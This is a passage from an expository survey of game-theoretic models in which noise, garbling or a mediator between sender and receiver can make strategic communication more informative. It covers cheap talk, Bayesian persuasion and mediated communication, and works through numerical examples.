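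Kosenko concludes that the receiver should want a mediator who prefers more disclosure than the sender does but, surprisingly, less than full disclosure. A chief executive who wanted the engineers to know everything would relay every message faithfully, so the board could produce any beliefs it liked and would return to 0.2 and 0.5. The engineers gain from the other chief executive because the noise that executive adds prevents the board from carrying out its preferred plan.

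An uninformative equilibrium also always exists, in which the board says the same thing whatever the state and the chief executive ignores the report. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the report carries no information, garbled or not, and the board cannot influence a chief executive who ignores it. With the payoffs above, the board earns 0 and the chief executive 1.

Kosenko also limits the players to a few messages. If the board had a third word, its choice would depend on how the chief executive responded to it. The equilibrium would survive if the chief executive treated the word as a "no", but if they treated it as a "yes" every time, the board could produce 0.2 and 0.5 again.

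The gain also depends on the timing. If the board moved first, as in the game of Arieli and colleagues, it would choose beliefs of 0.17 and 0.5. The chief executive would earn 1.21 by passing on the board's signal, against 1 for suppressing it, and the board would earn 10.39. The engineers would again guess correctly 70% of the time. This outcome cannot arise when the two choose at the same time, because a board that expected the chief executive to relay its signal faithfully would switch to 0.2 and 0.5.

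A sender can also reveal more without the receiver learning more. In Kwiek's *Babel* (2025), several senders choose their signals at once, and the receiver hears one of them at random without knowing whose message it is. Suppose that one message in five reaching the judge comes from a heckler who always says "guilty". To keep the judge's belief in guilt at 0.5 after an incriminating message, the prosecutor must now incriminate only 2/7 of innocent defendants, down from 3/7. The investigation is more accurate, but the judge's belief still ends up at 0 or 0.5, with the same probabilities as before. If three messages in seven came from the heckler, the prosecutor would have to reveal the truth fully to keep that belief at 0.5.

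In this model the hecklers are senders with their own aims. Kwiek finds that when two senders want similar outcomes but different amounts of disclosure, one adds noise and the other responds with more information, which provokes more noise. The escalation stops only when one sender contributes only noise or the other tries to reveal everything.

### A message that may get lost

The senders so far have committed to a reporting rule before learning the state. In *cheap talk*, the sender learns the state first and then sends whichever message serves them best. The messages themselves don't directly affect payoffs. The receiver believes a message only if the sender would have had no reason to send it in the wrong state. Noise can make the sender reveal more because it changes what the receiver does after each message, and therefore how much the sender gains by lying.

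Roger Myerson gave an early example in 1991 with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. In a game that fits his example, a manager knows whether a project is sound, and the engineers can launch, test or cancel it. The project is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

| | Launch | Test | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: manager, engineers | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Unsound: manager, engineers | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

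When messages are reliable, a manager who honestly reports an unsound project sees it cancelled and gets a payoff of 0. Claiming that the project is sound would get it launched, for a payoff of 1. The engineers therefore cannot believe the manager, so they test everything. The average payoff is 1 for the manager and 2 for the engineers.

Now suppose the manager sends a pigeon only if the project is sound. If it arrives, the engineers launch. If no pigeon arrives, one may have got lost, so the engineers still give the project a 1/3 chance of being sound. Testing is then as good for them as cancelling, and we can assume they test. A manager with an unsound project gets the test, worth 2, by sending nothing. Sending a pigeon would lead to a launch half the time and lower that manager's average payoff to 1.5. The manager is now honest in both states and earns 1.5 on average, and the engineers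 earn 2.25.

### How much noise is best

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies the effect in the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 million. A department head knows the right figure, and a finance director sets the budget. The director's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the right figure. The head would like 0.1 million more than the right figure, and the head's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and that higher amount.

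If messages always arrive, the head cannot credibly name a figure, because it would be tempted to name a higher one. It can credibly say which of two ranges contains the figure, 0 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 1. The director then sets the budget at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A head whose right figure is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so heads on either side of the boundary prefer to be honest. In any such arrangement, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, so at most two fit. The director's expected loss is 0.0308.

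Now suppose that one email in 126 goes missing. The head sends nothing if the right figure is below 0.04, one email if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and a different email if it is higher. When an email arrives, the director knows which range the figure is in and sets the midpoint, 0.18 or 0.66. Silence usually means a figure below 0.04 but sometimes a lost email, so the director sets 0.10, the average right figure across all cases in which nothing arrives.

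The head has no reason to lie. At a right figure of 0.04, the head wants 0.14, halfway between 0.10 and 0.18. At 0.32, they want 0.42, halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. If no emails went missing, the director would respond to silence with 0.02, and a head at 0.04 would send an email to get 0.18. The possibility of loss raises the budget the director sets after silence towards what the head wanted, which removes the temptation to exaggerate.

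The director's expected loss falls to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues split the change into three parts:

- The finer ranges would reduce the loss to 0.0280 if every email arrived.
- Losing the information in the missing emails raises it to 0.0285.
- Not knowing whether silence means a lost email raises it to 0.0300.

If the head's reporting rule is held fixed, the noise only hurts the director, as Blackwell's theorem requires. The noise helps overall because the head would not follow that rule without it. The head gains too, because in this model the head's expected loss always equals the director's plus the square of the bias.

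This is also the best result any mediator can achieve for a bias of 0.1. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) study mediators who hear the sender's report and pass on a recommendation by a fixed, possibly random, rule. For a bias b, no such mediator can bring the receiver's expected loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.03 here. Blume and colleagues show that the right level of noise reaches this bound whenever the bias is below 1/2. Their formula gives a best level of 1/126 at b = 0.1. A director who could commit to accepting an arbitrator's decision would do better still.

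A small enough amount of noise makes both the sender and the receiver better off at every bias below 1/2 except 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At those biases noise cannot help, because the best equilibrium with reliable messages already meets the bound. Too much noise can undo the gain, but when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, reliable messages convey nothing and any amount of noise short of losing every message is an improvement. Ivanov (2014) gives a general condition under which a mediator helps the receiver, including in some cases where direct talk is completely uninformative.

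### Mediators who cannot commit either

A person mediating with a fixed error rate would have to ignore their own interests. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov 2010) shows that a self-interested mediator can do just as well for the receiver. For any sender bias, there is a mediator with some bias of their own who gives the receiver the same expected payoff as the best fixed rule.

Suppose the head's bias is 0.2. Speaking directly to the director, the head can credibly reveal only whether the figure is above or below 0.1, and the director's expected loss is 0.0608. Now suppose the head reports through a deputy who wants budgets 0.2 *lower* than the right figure. The head tells the deputy "low" if the figure is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise. The deputy passes on every "low" but changes one "high" in sixteen to "low". The director sets 0.2 after a "low" and 0.6 after a "high".

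Each person is doing the best they can:

- A head at 0.2 wants 0.4, halfway between the two budgets. Heads with lower figures prefer 0.2, and those with higher figures prefer 0.6.
- A deputy who hears "high" expects the right figure to be 0.6, wants 0.4, and doesn't mind which message to send. One who hears "low" expects 0.1 and prefers the smaller budget.
- The director's budgets equal the average right figure after each message. Without the deputy's misreports, the average after a "low" would be only 0.1, and a head at 0.2 would say "high".

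The director's expected loss is 0.0533, the lowest that any mediator could achieve. The deputy's opposite bias produces the noise that keeps the head honest. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* similarly describes a senior official between a minister and a junior, whose garbling loosens the constraint on what the junior will truthfully report. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* argues that a mediator who leans the same way as the expert can also improve communication.

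An intermediary has to randomise to improve on direct talk. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) study chains of self-interested intermediaries and find that they never improve on direct talk in *pure* equilibria, where nobody randomises. In these equilibria the sender's message determines the receiver's action, so the sender could get the same actions by speaking to the receiver directly.

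Each intermediary can only add the condition that they must not prefer to pass on a different message. With the head's bias at 0.1 and reliable messages, the budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. An intermediary who hears "low" will pass it on if their ideal budget is at most 0.4, and one who hears "high" will pass it on if their ideal is at least 0.4. Both conditions hold when the intermediary's bias is between −0.25 and 0.25. A single person outside that range blocks all information, wherever they are in the chain, which agrees with Ambrus and colleagues' finding that the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter in pure equilibria. They add in their supplementary appendix that making an intermediary more biased in the same direction never creates a new pure equilibrium outcome.

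None of these conclusions holds once people randomise. Ambrus and colleagues give a condition under which every equilibrium has the same outcome as some pure-strategy equilibrium, so the simple rules apply. For chains that don't meet it, they only partly describe the mixed equilibria.

### Which beliefs a mediator can produce

Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, work out which belief distributions are possible when the mediator is committed and the sender is free to lie. We asked the same question about chains of fixed garblings. Their answer covers senders who care only about what the receiver does and not about the state, such as a seller who wants sales.

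Let q be the receiver's posterior and v the sender's payoff at that posterior. A mediator can produce a distribution of the pairs (q, v) if the posteriors average to the prior, each v comes from a best response of the receiver to q, and the covariance of q and v is zero. Zero covariance means that, averaged over all the messages, the sender's payoff does not rise or fall with the posterior.

The covariance condition is equivalent to the sender's honesty condition. With two states and a prior p, Bayes' rule implies that the distribution of messages after a report of state 1 is the overall distribution with each message weighted by q/p. The sender's expected payoff from reporting state 1 is therefore the average of vq, divided by p. This equals the overall average of v exactly when the covariance is zero. If the covariance were positive, a sender in state 0 would do better to report state 1.

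Direct cheap talk has a stricter condition than mediated communication. Every message must give the sender the same payoff, since the sender would otherwise choose the one with the highest payoff. A sender who commits in advance, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, faces neither condition.

Their example is a seller whose product suits one of two kinds of buyer. Two buyers are of type 0 and one is of type 1. Each will buy if the probability that the product suits them is at least 1/3. If q is the probability that it suits type 1, the seller makes two sales when q is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one when it is higher. Take a prior of 0.2. A platform that cannot check the seller's claims commits to the following rule:

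| Message | Buyers' belief | Sales | If the seller reports 0 | If the seller reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suits type 0" | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| "could be either" | 1/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| "suits type 1" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

A seller who reports 0 expects 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3 sales, and one who reports 1 expects 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3. Since both reports give the same expected sales, the seller has no reason to lie. Cheap talk would give the seller two sales, and a platform that could verify the product would raise the average to 2.6 by using only the first two messages.

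The message "suits type 1" hurts sales, but the platform needs it because otherwise a seller with a type-0 product would report 1 and be sure of three sales. Using it is still worthwhile because the good belief, 1/3, is closer to the prior than the bad one, 1, so a rare bad message is enough to offset a frequent good one. Corrao and Dai prove that, in general, a mediator can improve on cheap talk only if, in some direction away from the prior, there is a belief that gives the sender a higher payoff than cheap talk and a more distant one that gives a lower payoff. With finitely many actions, this condition is also sufficient at almost every prior.

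The buyers can gain too. In this example, their total expected payoff rises from 0.93 with no information to 1.02 under the platform's rule. Some cheap-talk equilibria would give them slightly more, but for priors below 1/6 the platform's rule gives them more than any cheap-talk equilibrium.

Corrao and Dai also show that a mediator who cannot verify reports never closes the whole gap between cheap talk and commitment. If a mediated plan gives the sender different payoffs after different messages, a sender who could commit would do better by making each message slightly more or less likely, in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below average. This raises the average payoff, and the average belief stays at the prior because payoffs and beliefs have zero covariance. The only plans this change cannot improve are those in which every message gives the sender the same payoff, and cheap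 talk can achieve those without a mediator.

As with chains of intermediaries, randomness is necessary. Corrao and Dai (2023), in *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that a mediator whose message is a fixed function of the sender's report can produce only what cheap talk can.

### Senders who do not know what garbling will follow

In all of these models the sender predicts the garbling correctly. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, describe a sender who does not. Their main model concerns leaks, where the receiver may learn more than the sender intended, but they also define a *garbling-robust* version for senders who fear that the receiver will learn less. Such a sender considers a set of possible garblings of each signal and judges the signal by the worst of them. The sender also assumes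 that an indifferent receiver will take the action the sender likes least.

Suppose that the prosecutor knows only that the clerk will misreport some share of results, the same in both directions and at most 20%, and that the judge will know the true share. Under the usual investigation, any misreporting would bring the judge's belief after an incriminating result below 0.5, and nobody would be convicted. To secure convictions whatever the clerk's error rate, the prosecutor must use the plan for the 80% clerk, which incriminates about 24% of innocent defendants. The judge then convicts at least 46% of defendants. The worst case for this plan is a perfect clerk, because one who misreports would incriminate more innocent people.

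Here the fear of garbling makes the prosecutor reveal more, but only because the prosecutor considers only some garblings possible. If a sender thought any garbling could happen, including total suppression of the signal, no signal could be worth more than silence, and the sender would have no reason to report anything.

Kitano and Yanagita consider a sender's preferences over pairs of a signal and a list of actions open to the receiver. They show that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the sender acts as if judging each signal by its worst garbling. They do not work out which signal such a sender should choose. One axiom requires the value of a signal to lie between the values of two of its garblings, so that the sender fears no loss worse than a garbling could cause. Another requires that the garblings the sender fears do not depend on which actions are open to the receiver. For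 example, a prosecutor who expected a clerk to become careless only in murder trials would violate this axiom.
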